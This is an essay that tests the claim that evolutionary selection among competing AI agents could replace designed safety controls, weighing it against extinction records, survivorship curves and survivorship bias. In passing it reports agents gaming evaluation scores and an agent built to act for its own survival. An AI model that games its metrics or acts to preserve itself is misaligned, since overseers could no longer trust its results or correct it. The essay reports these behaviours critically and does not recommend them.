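# What the extinction record says about relying on unguided selection for AI safety

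## The argument that four billion years of life make designed safety controls unnecessary

Some people who think about AI safety take evolution as a precedent. Life on Earth has survived for about four billion years without anyone managing its safety. They argue that a population of AI systems competing for resources should become safe in much the same way, as the failures die out and the successes multiply. People would then need to design few or no safety controls.

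The argument appears plainly in *AI Systems Have No Hunger* (2026), a thread on the discussion forum of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A self-described outsider, a science fiction writer with no engineering background, opened the thread with a proposal on 29 March. Two days later, replying to another participant's long memo on oversight, the writer said that nature "doesn't need a governance department". The writer argued that good DNA and physical laws are enough for everything else to emerge, that nature finds the solution that works with the fewest resources, and that "four billion years of evidence suggest that's enough."

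An amateur wrote this forum proposal, some of it with help from Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic. It still deserves a fair statement because its mechanism is quite specific.

### The forum proposal

Each agent (a program that runs on an AI model and acts with some independence) holds a balance of "I-Coins", which stand for computing credit. An agent spends coins to answer a user and earns them when other agents read its answers and pay from their own balances, according to how good they judge the answers to be. Judging also costs coins, but it makes the judge more visible and so more likely to earn. Users see every balance as a health bar and choose which agent to talk to. When an agent's balance reaches zero, the platform permanently deletes it, and the remaining agents may absorb any useful data it held. According to the proposal, existing AI systems lose nothing when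 they give a poor answer. The hope is that agents would develop thrift, self-monitoring and even empathy if they could not survive without them.

The sentence about four billion years makes a much stronger claim than the design it defends, which does include safety controls. *AI Systems Have No Hunger* keeps four fixed constraints, which the author likens to read-only memory because no agent could argue its way past them. Agents may not modify their own core architecture, tamper with balances or votes, hide from people that they are AIs, or give instructions likely to cause physical harm. The design also includes auditors called "Olympians", powerful models aligned by traditional methods that sit outside the coin economy and occasionally give agents bonuses or penalties they cannot predict. The author would withdraw the auditors gradually and bring them back if behaviour got worse. By 6 April,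 in the same paper, the author was calling the scheme "directed evolutionary engineering", with the industrial aim of producing assistants that are better for people to work with.

Kevin Kelly made a similar argument in *The Nine Laws of God*, a chapter of his 1994 book *Out of Control*. He held that governance of a large connected system has to arise from humble acts done locally and in parallel, "and not from a central command". A software project called Conway has put the survival rule into code. *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* (Christopher, 2026) describes the project's Automaton, an agent that monitors its own wallet, cuts its spending when funds run low and stops running when they are gone. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objected that such agents lengthen the feedback loop between people and AI.

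### How selection works, with and without a chooser

Natural selection is the process by which heritable variants that leave more copies become more common. In the biologist Richard Lewontin's formulation, it requires that individuals differ, that the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and that offspring tend to resemble their parents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* illustrates the process with an example from Darwin. Wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and starve less often. They leave more cubs, which inherit their long legs, so the trait spreads through the population over many generations. The same conditions can hold outside biology. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) applies them to language-model agents. Agents that go bankrupt are replaced by mutated copies of profitable ones.

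A standard model from genetics, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also sets out, makes the bookkeeping explicit. Suppose that a gene comes in two versions, A and a, with frequencies p and q, and that every individual carries two copies. Let d, h and r be the fitness of individuals with two, one and no copies of A. The frequency of A in the next generation is then

p′ = (dp² + hpq) / (dp² + 2hpq + rq²)

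Fitness here is the number of individuals that each one contributes to the next generation, and the three values are 2, 1.8 and 1.6. If A starts at 10 per cent, it rises to about 11.1 per cent in one generation, while the population grows by 64 per cent. If all three values are divided by four, A still rises to 11.1 per cent because the factor cancels, but the population shrinks by 59 per cent. The equation describes which variants gain on others, and it gives the same result whether the population is growing or dying out, so a population can keep adapting until it goes extinct.

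Selection is unguided when nobody chooses which variants reproduce or what counts as success, as would be the case if long-legged wolves became more common in the wild. Selection is guided when someone makes those choices, as a breeder does who wants calmer dogs and picks the parents. Darwin used breeding to explain selection in the wild, and the two kinds are easy to confuse because heredity works the same way in both. A deliberate control is a safeguard that someone designs, installs and maintains to prevent a foreseen harm, such as a fence around a kennel or a limit on the files an AI agent may open.

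The forum proposal mixes all of these. Agents compete for coins, but the platform's designers decide what earns coins and which agents users see first, and users then make some choices themselves. That is largely guided selection. The four constraints and the auditors are deliberate controls. The history of life before people began breeding plants and animals is evidence only about unguided selection. If the scheme worked, it would be hard to know how much of its success came from unguided selection and how much from the designers. The difference between guided and unguided selection may matter a great deal for safety. According to *The Selfish Machine*, selection by people who want docile AIs need not favour selfish ones, but AIs that reproduce without human supervision could gravely endanger society.

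### The six premises

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Living systems have lasted for about four billion years.
2. Lasting that long shows that they are safe.
3. What has lasted is the kind of thing whose safety matters to us.
4. It lasted without needing any controls.
5. Selection would do the same for AI systems.
6. The losses on the way are acceptable.

Therefore AI systems shaped by competition and selection need few deliberate controls, or none.

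The forum author never lists these steps, but the conclusion depends on all of them. Each can be read in a way that makes it true, or at least defensible. However, it is difficult to find true readings that fit together.

The claim that living systems have lasted is true of life as a whole but not of most species that have ever existed. For the claim to carry over to AI, "living systems" would have to mean something comparable to what people deploy, such as a particular model or a service built on it. The unbroken line of descent from the first cells is more comparable to AI as a technology, so it supports only the claim that some AI system will always be running, which is a weak claim about safety.

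Premise 2 supports the conclusion only if "safe" means that a system is unlikely to fail from now on, including in conditions it has not yet met. The premise has serious support. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argued that the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations in more than three billion years, and that it could not have done so if such variations carried any real risk of ending all life. Nature "might not be smart", they wrote, but its longer track record leaves less uncertainty. If each exposure brings ruin with probability r, the chance of surviving n exposures is (1 − r)ⁿ. With r at one in ten thousand, survival is already less likely than not after about 7,000 exposures, and after 100,000 the chance is roughly 1 in 22,000. Surviving trillions of exposures therefore suggests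 that r is minute, although nobody would be around to record a run that failed.

The run, though, supports confidence only in more of the same kind of exposure. Taleb and colleagues also explained why the risk has been so low. A mutation begins in one place, oceans, mountains and differences in climate slow its spread, and a harmful variant usually dies out near where it arose. They put engineered, globally connected systems in the opposite category, and when they applied their principle to genetically modified crops, they concluded that severe limits were needed. They objected partly because an engineered variant can quickly become a large part of a species, which a wild mutation almost never does. Similarly, a company that updates a popular AI model delivers the same change to all its users within days. So although Taleb and colleagues defend nature's track record, their argument gives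 little support for extending it to AI.

Premise 3 holds only if selection preserves what people want to protect. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) asked when medicine could hope to improve on the evolved human body. One of their answers was "value discordance", meaning that evolution's standard is reproductive success and ours is not. The sickle-cell gene, which they used in the same chapter to show how evolution can get stuck, also illustrates this difference. One copy of the gene protects against malaria, while two copies cause an anaemia that can kill. When both parents carry a single copy, each child has a one in four chance of inheriting two. Selection nevertheless keeps the gene common where malaria is common, because carriers of one copy reproduce more successfully than everyone else. This is a success by evolution's standard, but a hospital would not buy a device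 that could protect most patients only by making some of the others fatally ill.

The claim that life needed no controls could mean that nobody designed any, which is true, or that none existed. Only the second reading would justify doing without controls, and the forum author gave it up within days, agreeing that nature has a kind of built-in governance. The remaining claim is about where controls come from. Perhaps selection can produce them unaided, given time, but then the argument has to account for the losses incurred while waiting for them.

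For premise 5 to hold, selection among AIs would have to resemble selection among organisms in the respects that kept life going. Bostrom and Sandberg's idea of "changed tradeoffs" gives a general reason for doubt, since a system tuned to one environment may be badly tuned for another. A participant in the forum thread *AI Systems Have No Hunger* warned more specifically that once survival depends on a score, agents will optimise the score and neglect whatever it was supposed to measure. The author replied that nature is full of cheats, such as mimics and parasites, that evolution never gets rid of them, and that cheating only has to be less advantageous than honest work. This is a good but incomplete reply, because somebody has to put cheats at that disadvantage. In software, as the other participant pointed out, even the "physical laws" are design choices. If selection produces safe AI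 only where people have set the incentives correctly, then setting them is itself an important deliberate control.

The author acknowledged that most agents would be "mice", opportunists that game the evaluations, but said it would not matter if they made up 90 per cent of the population so long as the rest were extraordinary. Many people would accept this if the only losses were deleted programs. But the proposal also relies on users to deprive bad agents of income by going elsewhere, and users will often learn that an agent is bad by getting bad answers from it, so some of the losses fall on users. Premise 6 would have to mean that these losses are bounded and recoverable, and that the people who bear them have agreed to do so.

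### Where the five mass extinctions come in

On 1 April another participant in *AI Systems Have No Hunger* pointed out that internal laws have not entirely governed evolution even on Earth, citing the five mass extinctions. The participant then set this aside because such factors "probably don't affect the essence of this discussion very much". That is reasonable if the question is whether selection can produce complex behaviour, since a simulated world has no meteorites unless someone programs them. But the claim about four billion years of evidence is about safety, and the extinctions matter to at least three of the premises behind it.

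A mass extinction is a geologically short interval in which an unusually large share of species dies out. Premise 1 holds for the biosphere as a whole, which survived all five mass extinctions, but not for the great many lineages that died out in them. Taleb and colleagues note that the damage shows most clearly in the fossils of marine animals, while plants and land insects held up comparatively well.

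The rarity of these events is a problem for premise 2. They come millions of years apart, and a species can flourish for that whole time with no sign in its record of the event that will end it. Taleb and colleagues make the same point about finance, where the calm that lasted from the 1980s until the crash of 2008 misled people who relied on historical data. They add that nobody knows how much of the mass extinctions was due to meteorites and volcanoes and how much to cascades, in which the loss of some species brought down others that depended on them. If cascades played a large part, the extinctions came partly from connections among living things, and a market of AI agents that pay, judge and copy one another would have many similar connections.

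Premise 6 is easier to accept when losses happen one at a time, because the survivors can fill the gap. In a mass extinction, a large part of the living world dies out at nearly the same time. Anyone who cites the four billion years as evidence that unguided selection works also has to count the losses from the five mass extinctions.

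## How often evolved species die out

The argument's first premise is that living systems have lasted for about four billion years. Life as a whole has lasted that long without a break, but individual species appear and die out much faster, and biologists can estimate how fast.

The background extinction rate is the usual rate at which species die out between mass extinctions. Biologists measure it in extinctions per million species-years, or E/MSY. A species-year is one species existing for one year, so a thousand species followed for a thousand years add up to a million species-years. At 1 E/MSY, a species has about a one-in-a-million chance of dying out each year.

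For mammals, estimates run as high as 1.8 E/MSY. Ten thousand species living through one century supply a million species-years, so at that rate about 1.8 of them should die out. A biologist who kept watch over all 10,000 for a forty-year career would have roughly an even chance of seeing no extinction at all. Yet the average species would last only about 560,000 years (a million divided by 1.8). If the risk stays constant at μ per year, the chance that a species survives for t years is

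e^(−μt)

At a constant rate of 1.8 extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY), a species has a 99.98 per cent chance of surviving a century, a 17 per cent chance of surviving a million years and about one chance in 66 million of surviving ten million. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall used the same constant-rate formula to study natural risks to humanity in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), and noted that a constant risk approximates the durations of many fossil groups well.

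### Why fossils and family trees give different rates

Palaeontologists estimate extinction rates from the first and last known fossils of each species. They count the species whose record ends during a given period, then divide by the total time that all species existed within that period. The last known fossil usually dates from well before the species died out, so careful estimates also account for how often the group leaves fossils. The count misses most species that were rare or had no hard parts.

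Biologists can also infer past extinctions from the shape of a dated family tree, which they build by comparing the genes of living species. Suppose each line branches at rate λ and dies out at rate μ. Early in the tree, the lines that lead to living species accumulate at rate λ − μ, because some of the lines that formed then have since died out. Near the present, they accumulate at rate λ, because the newest lines have not had time to die out. The difference between the two rates gives μ.

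Extinction rates are hard to estimate from living species alone. Sanmartín and Meseguer (2016), in *Extinction in Phylogenetics and Biogeography*, simulated trees that each ended with 20 living species. When the extinction rate was half the rate at which species formed, the trees contained an average of 26 extinct species. When it was 95 per cent, the average was 351. Leaving some living species out of a tree flattens the upturn in the number of lineages near the present, and the estimated extinction rate can then fall almost to zero. A simulated mass extinction that removed 90 per cent of lineages produced trees much like those from a steadily high extinction rate.

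do Rosario Petrucci, May and Heath (2025), in *Fossils improve extinction-rate estimates under state-dependent diversification models*, checked the method against histories whose true rates they had set themselves. They ran each simulation until 100 species were alive, then estimated the rates with and without fossils. From the living species alone, the estimated extinction rates clustered close to zero, well below the true values. Adding fossils brought them nearer the truth.

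Part of the disagreement would remain even with perfect data, because the two methods count different events. Palaeontologists recognise species mainly by their form. If a species changes so much that its later members get a new name, the old species ends in the fossil record although no population died out. The same happens when a species splits into two that both look new. Neither event ends a branch in a family tree. Silvestro, Warnock and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the gap between palaeontological and neontological speciation and extinction rate estimates*, put this into a formula. Let μ be the rate at which lines die out with no successor, β the share of branchings that replace the parent with two new species, and λₐ the rate at which a line turns into a new species without branching. The extinction rate in the fossil record is then

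μ* = μ + βλ + λₐ

In one of their simulations, λ was 0.2, μ was 0.16, β was 0.7 and λₐ was 0.16, which makes the fossil rate 0.46. That is nearly three times μ, the rate at which lines really ended. Silvestro and colleagues then compared fossils with evolutionary trees for nine groups of animals and plants, and found significantly different rates in six. Four of those six showed the kind of gap the formula predicts, including a 3- to 18-fold gap for the cats, hyenas, mongooses and their relatives. Ferns also fitted once the rates could vary over time, but corals did not.

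Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected several published estimates for mammals. *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* (Andermann, Faurby and colleagues, 2020) cites another for North America and adds a new one for the start of the Late Pleistocene, 126,000 years ago.

| Estimate | E/MSY | Average duration of a species |
|---|---|---|
| Mammals, fossils, highest median | 1.8 | 560,000 years |
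| Mammals of the past 66 million years, fossils | 0.4 | 2.5 million years |
| North American mammals, same period | 0.249 | 4 million years |
| Primates, family trees | 0.219–0.359 | 2.8–4.6 million years |
| Mammals 126,000 years ago, dated extinctions | 0.039 | 26 million years |
| Mammals, family trees | 0.023 | 43 million years |

The usual range of 0.4 to 1.8 E/MSY comes from fossils. The lowest figure is hard to believe as a rate for species, because it implies that more than a fifth of the mammal species alive 66 million years ago should still exist, and none does in recognisable form. The figure for 126,000 years ago is probably too low as well, since it counts only known extinctions, and some species must have vanished without leaving a fossil that anyone has found.

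### Where the 99 per cent figure comes from

More than 99 per cent of all species that have ever existed are extinct, according to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who cite a book by the palaeontologist David Raup. Most species left no fossils, so the figure is inferred from how quickly species replace one another. *Q&A*, an overview of extinction and the human impact on it, gives the average lifespan of an animal species in the fossil record as around 1 to 10 million years, with the higher end more common. The animal record covers about 600 million years. If the number of species stayed level and each lasted 5 million years, the whole set would have been replaced about 120 times. The species alive today would then be about one in 120 of all that have existed, and a little over 99 per cent would be extinct.

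The number of living species affects the total that have ever lived, but it cancels out of the percentage that are extinct. With 5 to 10 million species alive now, the range that *Ecological science and tomorrow's world* calls plausible, the same calculation gives a total of 600 million to 1.2 billion. The percentage does depend on the other inputs. If species last 10 million years on average, the extinct share falls to about 98 per cent, and if past diversity also averaged only half of today's, it falls to about 97. But rare and local species seldom fossilise and probably die out sooner, which would push the share back up. The exact figure is therefore uncertain, but only quite strange assumptions would bring it below 90 per cent.

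A more serious weakness is that the count treats a species as extinct if it evolved into another, even though its line continued. Every living species has a long chain of such ancestors. Correcting for this would help the argument from four billion years, though perhaps less than one might expect. If only about a third of fossil disappearances were lines that ended, as in the simulation by Silvestro and colleagues, a turnover of 120 sets would still leave about 40 ended lines for every species alive today.

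The correction may not be appropriate when the question is about safety. Leaving out species that evolved into new ones makes sense for finding out whether a line of descent will continue. But someone who depends on a system behaving as it does now should probably count those species as extinct, because the system may no longer behave that way once it has turned into something else. Nearly every species has died out by either count, although life as a whole never has.

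### The mass extinctions

Five mass extinctions stand out in the past 541 million years: the end-Ordovician, the Late Devonian, the end-Permian, the end-Triassic and the end-Cretaceous. Palaeontologists commonly estimate that each killed about three quarters of species or more. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also count 13 smaller ones, for a total of 18, or roughly one every 30 million years.

The end-Permian extinction, about 252 million years ago, was the worst, eliminating roughly 95 per cent of species. Most geologists attribute it to enormous volcanic eruptions in what is now Siberia, which heated the climate and left much of the ocean short of oxygen. The trilobites, which had lived in the seas for some 270 million years, died out. Losses look smaller when palaeontologists count genera (groups of closely related species), because a genus survives if any one of its species does. If the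 losses had fallen at random, a genus with ten species would have had a 40 per cent chance of surviving, while each of its species had a 5 per cent chance.

The speed of the end-Permian losses is much less certain than their size. Wong Hearing, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Humans could become the greatest driver of biosphere net gain*, spread the losses over about 60,000 years, give or take 48,000, and arrived at about 15 E/MSY, according to the Anthropology.net article *Humans rank 2nd of 31 episodes for speed of biosphere loss* (2026). This is surprisingly low, only eight times the highest background estimate for mammals. One reason is that the calculation divides by the original number of species for the whole period, although fewer and fewer were left. For 95 per cent of species to die out in 60,000 years at a constant risk, that risk has to be about 50 E/MSY. If most of the extinctions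 came in short bursts, the rate during those bursts was higher still.

The end-Cretaceous extinction, 66 million years ago, shows how short a burst of extinction can be. An asteroid about ten kilometres across struck what is now the Gulf of Mexico, and the dark, cold period that followed caused ecosystems to collapse. Tierwelt's *Zweitschnellstes Massenaussterben* (2026) reports that the impact probably had its strongest effect within 20 to 30 years. About three quarters of species died out, including every dinosaur except the birds. At a background rate of 1.8 E/MSY, a loss of that size would have taken about 770,000 years. Recovery from such crises often took several million years.

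The five great extinctions account for only a small share of all species extinctions. If each removed about 80 per cent of the species then alive, together they removed the equivalent of four full sets of living species. Over the same 541 million years, with species lasting 5 million years on average, turnover removed more than a hundred sets, so about 96 per cent of extinctions happened at other times. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list gradual environmental change, evolutionary arms races and local competition among the causes. The record is relevant to AI even though a software platform will not have asteroids or volcanoes, because most of it would be the same without them and part of it comes from competition, which the forum author wants to rely on.

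### The other human species

*Homo sapiens* is the only surviving species of a group that once had many. *Homo habilis* lasted about 700,000 years and *Homo erectus* more than 1.7 million. For hominins (humans and their extinct relatives on our side of the split from chimpanzees), Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report a median species duration of about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after allowing for gaps in the fossil record. They note that hominins seem to have died out somewhat faster than typical mammals.

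Some of these species have descendants alive today. *Homo erectus* may be one of our ancestors, and most people whose families come from outside Africa carry a little Neanderthal DNA. Neanderthals made tools, used fire and lived through several ice ages, but they disappeared as a separate population about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of the spread of modern humans through Europe. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think our lineage probably drove some of the other hominins to extinction, which they call an early form of human-caused extinction risk.

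### When a more capable competitor arrived

The spread of modern humans is probably the closest thing in the record to a test of what happens when selection produces one species far more capable than the rest. Andermann and colleagues dated the disappearance of all 351 mammal species known to have died out in the past 126,000 years. They estimate that the extinction rate rose in four steps. The first two overlap with the human settlement of Australia and the Americas, and the last came between 120 and 180 years ago. Large animals suffered the heaviest losses. According to *Potential plant extinctions with the loss of the Pleistocene mammoth steppe*, 97 of 150 genera of large animals have died out in the past 50,000 years.

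Some scientists blame the changing climate of the ice ages for many of these losses. To test this, Andermann and colleagues simulated the decline in the number of mammal species, letting the extinction rate depend on one factor at a time, and compared the results with the real decline. Simulations based on human population density reproduced it with 96 per cent accuracy. Those based on global temperature reached 64 per cent, which was not significantly better than the 59 per cent from a model in which nothing changed. Human population growth and species loss both accelerated towards the present, so the match alone is weak evidence that one caused the other. The timing is more persuasive, because extinctions rose at different dates in different places, and in most places the rise roughly followed the arrival of people.

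Andermann and colleagues put today's extinction rate for mammals at around 1,700 times the rate at the start of their period. Much of that multiple comes from their very low starting rate. Their current rate, about 62 extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY), is about 155 times a background rate of 0.4 and 34 times a background rate of 1.8. Estimates for other groups vary even more. *A review of recent and future marine extinctions* gives a range of 0.1 to 100 E/MSY for life on land, and cites a higher estimate of 150 to 260 from Cowie, Bouchet and Fontaine (2022), in *The Sixth Mass Extinction*. At that higher rate, 150,000 to 260,000 of the 2 million known species would have died out since 1500, though the review notes that the upper end of the estimate may be too high.

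Researchers disagree, with some bitterness, about whether this amounts to a sixth mass extinction. In 2023 Gerardo Ceballos and Paul Ehrlich argued that genera of land vertebrates were dying out at a rapidly accelerating rate. Wiens and Saban (2025), in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, looked at all plants and animals. They found that 102 genera had been lost since 1500, or 0.45 per cent of those that conservationists have assessed. Three quarters of the lost genera had lived only on islands, and the losses peaked around 1900. Saban and Wiens also studied 912 species that died out over the same 500 years. They warned against projecting those losses forward, because invasive species on islands caused most of them, while the main threat today is habitat destruction (University of Arizona, *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and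 animal groups, study shows*). Robert Cowie objected that playing down a sixth mass extinction "gives support to those who would happily allow it to happen" (quoted in The Spectator Australia, 2025), which may be true but is not evidence about the extinction rate.

Much of the dispute disappears when totals and rates are considered separately. Wiens and Saban found that 21 mammal genera had died out, only 1.6 per cent of the total. Over about 525 years, that is some 30 extinctions per million genus-years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite one fossil estimate of the background rate for mammal genera of 0.165, so the recent rate is roughly 180 times higher. At the recent rate, mammals would still take about 45,000 years to lose three quarters of their genera. That is a very long time for a conservation plan, but shorter than the estimated length of the end-Permian extinction. Nobody knows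 whether the rate will hold, though the peak around 1900 suggests that it may not. But Tierwelt also reports that the total mass of wild land mammals has fallen by about 60 per cent since 1850, so the remaining species have far fewer members to lose.

In a recent study, Wong Hearing and colleagues ranked 31 upheavals in the history of life by speed and placed the present one second, behind only the asteroid impact. Tierwelt reports their caution that short bursts in the older crises may have gone undetected, and adds that high speed does not mean total losses are equal. A 2025 comparison described by the University of York found that today's losses are not on the scale of those the asteroid caused. It judged them most similar to an extinction about 34 million years ago, when the climate cooled and ice sheets formed across Antarctica.

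Africa has lost a smaller share of its mammal species during the human expansion than most places. Andermann and colleagues estimate that it lost 15 of 1,027 over the past 126,000 years, and their preferred model shows no rise in its extinction rate. The usual explanation is that African mammals evolved alongside hominins, perhaps for several million years, and adapted as hominins slowly became better hunters. This is good evidence that selection can prepare species for a dangerous newcomer if the newcomer improves slowly enough. In the Caribbean, which people reached only in the past 7,000 years or so, 47 of the 92 mammal species have gone extinct.

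## Whether surviving for a long time makes a lineage safer

Long exposure to hominins probably protected Africa's mammals, but the argument from four billion years depends on a much more general claim, that lasting a long time shows that a living system is safe. Palaeontologists can test this claim on lineages because they know roughly when thousands of species and genera appeared and died out. If the claim is right, old lineages should die out less often than young ones.

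### The law of constant extinction

The biologist Leigh Van Valen made this comparison in 1973, using fossil groups from land and sea. He used the survivorship curve, a tool from ecology that shows what share of a group is still alive at each age. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so a straight line means the same proportion dies in every interval. *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion* (Žliobaitė, 2024) describes three types of curve.

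| Type | Shape of the curve | Risk of dying out | What a long past suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Shallow at first, then steeper | Rises with age | Less time left |
| II | Straight line | Same at every age | Nothing either way |
| III | Steep at first, then shallower | Falls with age | More time left |

The argument from four billion years needs extinction risk to fall as a lineage ages (Type III), but Van Valen mostly found constant risk (Type II). His law of constant extinction holds that, among lineages in the same ecological setting, the chance of dying out in the next interval does not depend on age. Earlier tests on mammals used genera and families. Žliobaitė repeated the test with species and found nearly straight survivorship lines, which indicate nearly constant risk, for the six largest orders, including rodents, carnivores and primates. Hominins were an exception because their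 risk seemed to rise with age, though their fossils are few and researchers may have divided them into too many species.

A straight line corresponds to a constant rate of background extinction, so a species that has already lasted five million years is no more likely to survive the next million than a new one.

Van Valen explained this with the Red Queen hypothesis, named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Selection keeps adapting a species to its surroundings, but those surroundings consist largely of other species, which are evolving too. According to *Running with the Red Queen* (2014), adaptations in one species lead to counteradaptations in others, so average relative fitness stays the same however much they all change. In a line that Žliobaitė quotes, Van Valen wrote that "no species can ever win and new adversaries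 grinningly replace the losers". If he was right, millions of years of competition can make a lineage much better at competing without making it any less likely to die out, which is a problem for a proposal that relies on competition to make AI agents safe.

Fossil lineages tend to spread, peak and then shrink, which looks more like ageing than like a constant risk of extinction. *Reconciling taxon senescence with the Red Queen's Hypothesis* (2017) suggests that the two can fit together because interactions with other species mainly affect when a lineage peaks, while changes in the physical environment mainly affect when it dies out. A lineage can therefore compete very well with other species and still have no protection against whatever eventually makes it extinct.

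### The Lindy effect

People often expect technologies and ideas to follow the opposite rule, that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will continue to last. This is called the Lindy effect, after Lindy's, a New York delicatessen where comedians traded theories about how long shows would run. Under this rule, a show is expected to run for as long again as it already has, so one that has run for two years should last another two.

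In mathematical terms, the share of things that last beyond age t falls as a power of t:

S(t) = (m/t)^a

Here m is the youngest age at which the rule applies, and a sets how quickly things disappear. The risk at age t is a/t, so something ten times as old has a tenth of the risk. If a is greater than 1, the expected remaining life is t/(a − 1), which equals the present age when a is 2. For life on Earth, that would be about four billion more years, but astronomers expect the brightening Sun to make the planet uninhabitable well before then. The rule doesn't account for foreseeable hazards that have not yet arrived.

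A group of lineages can show a pattern much like the Lindy effect even if each lineage fits Van Valen's law. Suppose that each lineage has a constant risk of extinction, but some have higher risks than others. The riskiest tend to die out first, so the average risk among the survivors falls even though no lineage has become safer. If the risks follow a gamma distribution, a common model for positive quantities with a long upper tail, the average risk among survivors of age t is a/(b + t), where a and b are constants. With a at 2 and b at one million years, the average risk starts at 2 per million years and falls to 0.2 among lineages that have lasted nine million years. Only 1 per cent of lineages last that long.

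### What happened to old lineages

Many fossil groups depart from Van Valen's law. Finnegan, Payne and Wang (2008), in *The Red Queen revisited*, found that older genera of marine animals were less likely to die out than younger ones in most intervals of the past 541 million years. Older genera tend to contain more species and live across more of the sea, either of which might protect them. Age still made a difference after the researchers allowed for both.

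This is the best evidence for premise 2 in the fossil record, but it supports only part of the premise. The difference in extinction risk was greatest among the youngest genera, and through most of the record Finnegan and colleagues found no link between age and risk among the older ones. A genus seems to be at higher risk while it is young, and after that a very long record indicates little more safety than a moderately long one. The pattern also did not hold in some intervals, including the latest Permian and the Triassic, and the researchers could not rule out that it came from how people collect and classify fossils.

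Insects did not follow the marine pattern. In *Multiple drivers and lineage-specific insect extinctions during the Permo–Triassic* (2022), Jouault, Nel and colleagues modelled extinction risk in 1,784 fossil genera as proportional to age raised to the power φ − 1. If φ is 1, age makes no difference, and if it is greater than 1, older lineages are at more risk. In two calm periods the estimates were 2.3 and 1.8, but the plausible range for both included 1. For the end-Permian crisis, when about 83 per cent of insect genera died out, the estimate was 9.2, with a plausible range of 2.4 to 18.7. Jouault and colleagues suggest that the old lineages could not change quickly enough as the forests they had adapted to disappeared.

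Some dinosaurs show a similar pattern. Condamine, Guinot and colleagues (2021), in *Dinosaur biodiversity declined well before the asteroid impact*, applied the same kind of model to 247 species from six families. Age made no detectable difference over the Late Cretaceous as a whole, but φ was about 1.7 in the last few million years before the impact. The extinction rate in that period was 0.03 per million years for a species that had existed for 100,000 years, 0.17 for one that had existed for one million years, and 0.92 for one that had existed for ten million. Condamine and colleagues think that the dinosaurs may have stopped producing new forms as the climate cooled. Other palaeontologists doubt that there was a decline at all and attribute the apparent one to patchy fossils, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from insects.

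*The rise, decline and fall of clades* (2025), which covers 27 groups of related species, finds that lineages generally become more vulnerable to extinction with age. Marine genera show the opposite pattern, so *Origins of Biodiversity* (2016) seems right that age can either raise or lower the risk. Surviving a long stable period did not protect the insects or, probably, the dinosaurs when their surroundings changed, and may even have been a sign that they were vulnerable.

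### The dispute over neutral theory

Even where young species die out more often, the old ones are not necessarily better in any way. James Saulsbury and colleagues explained the pattern with neutral theory, which assumes that competing species are ecologically alike and that their fates depend more or less on chance. According to the University of Kansas' *Scientists may have cracked the 'aging process' in species* (2024), a new species either dies out or grows from a small population into a larger, less vulnerable one, but its competitors can always replace it.

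A random walk shows why small populations are more likely to die out. Suppose a population is equally likely to gain or lose one individual at each step. If it now has n individuals, its chance of reaching N before it dies out is n/N. A population of 10 has a 1 per cent chance of reaching 1,000, and one of 500 has a 50 per cent chance. Young species start small, so they die out more often, and the species that last are mostly those that happened to grow.

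Saulsbury and colleagues found that the theory closely fitted the lifespans of graptoloids, an extinct group of floating sea animals. Johnson (2025), in *Curve-fitting alone cannot validate neutral theory*, replied that this was extremely weak evidence, because most theories can produce a curve that simple. He offered a model in which species did not compete, and reported that it could also give young species a higher extinction risk. He also listed other possible causes: young species may turn into new ones, they may live in only a few places, and species with high extinction rates rarely survive long enough to become old.

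In *Reply to Johnson*, Saulsbury, Parins-Fukuchi and colleagues (2025) answered that they had never claimed a good fit proved that species are neutral. They also said they could not reproduce Johnson's results. When they rebuilt his model from its description, species that reached their maximum population got "stuck" there and never died out.

Johnson's model may well be faulty, but his general point about curves still holds, and other evidence counts against neutral theory. If chance changes in population size drive extinction, common species should last longer than rare ones. Trubovitz, Renaudie and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Abundance does not predict extinction risk in the fossil record of marine plankton*, using 189 species of radiolarians, single-celled plankton that build glassy skeletons, from the Southern Ocean and 101 from the tropical Pacific. Abundance did not usefully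 predict how long a species lasted in either region. Saulsbury himself cautioned in the university's article that nobody yet knows how widely the neutral explanation applies, and things may look very different over a human lifetime.

Neither side of this dispute supports premise 2 much. If neutral theory is right, old species are safer because they have more members, and they can lose that advantage by chance, just as they gained it. If Johnson is right, several other mechanisms could be at work, but most of those he lists don't make a species tougher either.

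### Survivorship bias

One of Johnson's alternatives, that high-risk species are short-lived, is a case of survivorship bias, the error of judging a group only by the members that lasted long enough to be seen. Suppose 8,000 lineages, none of which ever changes, face a series of equally severe crises. Half are fragile and survive each crisis with probability 0.5, while the rest are tough and survive each with probability 0.9.

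| Crises so far | Fragile lineages left | Tough lineages left | Average chance of surviving the next crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 70% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 3,600 | 76% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 3,240 | 81% |
| 3 | 500 | 2,916 | 84% |

Lineages that have survived three crises do much better on average in the next than the original group did in its first, but only because most of the fragile lineages have died out. A fragile lineage that has survived three crises still has a 50 per cent chance of surviving the fourth. A palaeontologist who saw only the averages might wrongly conclude that lineages learn from crises.

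The last column would look the same if every lineage had really improved from 70 to 84 per cent. Whether survival improves lineages or only sorts them matters to anyone who hopes that selection will make a particular AI system safe. If it improves them, a risky system might become safe if people keep it running for long enough, but if it only sorts them, running the system for longer just gives it more chances to fail.

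### Toughness and luck in marine fossils

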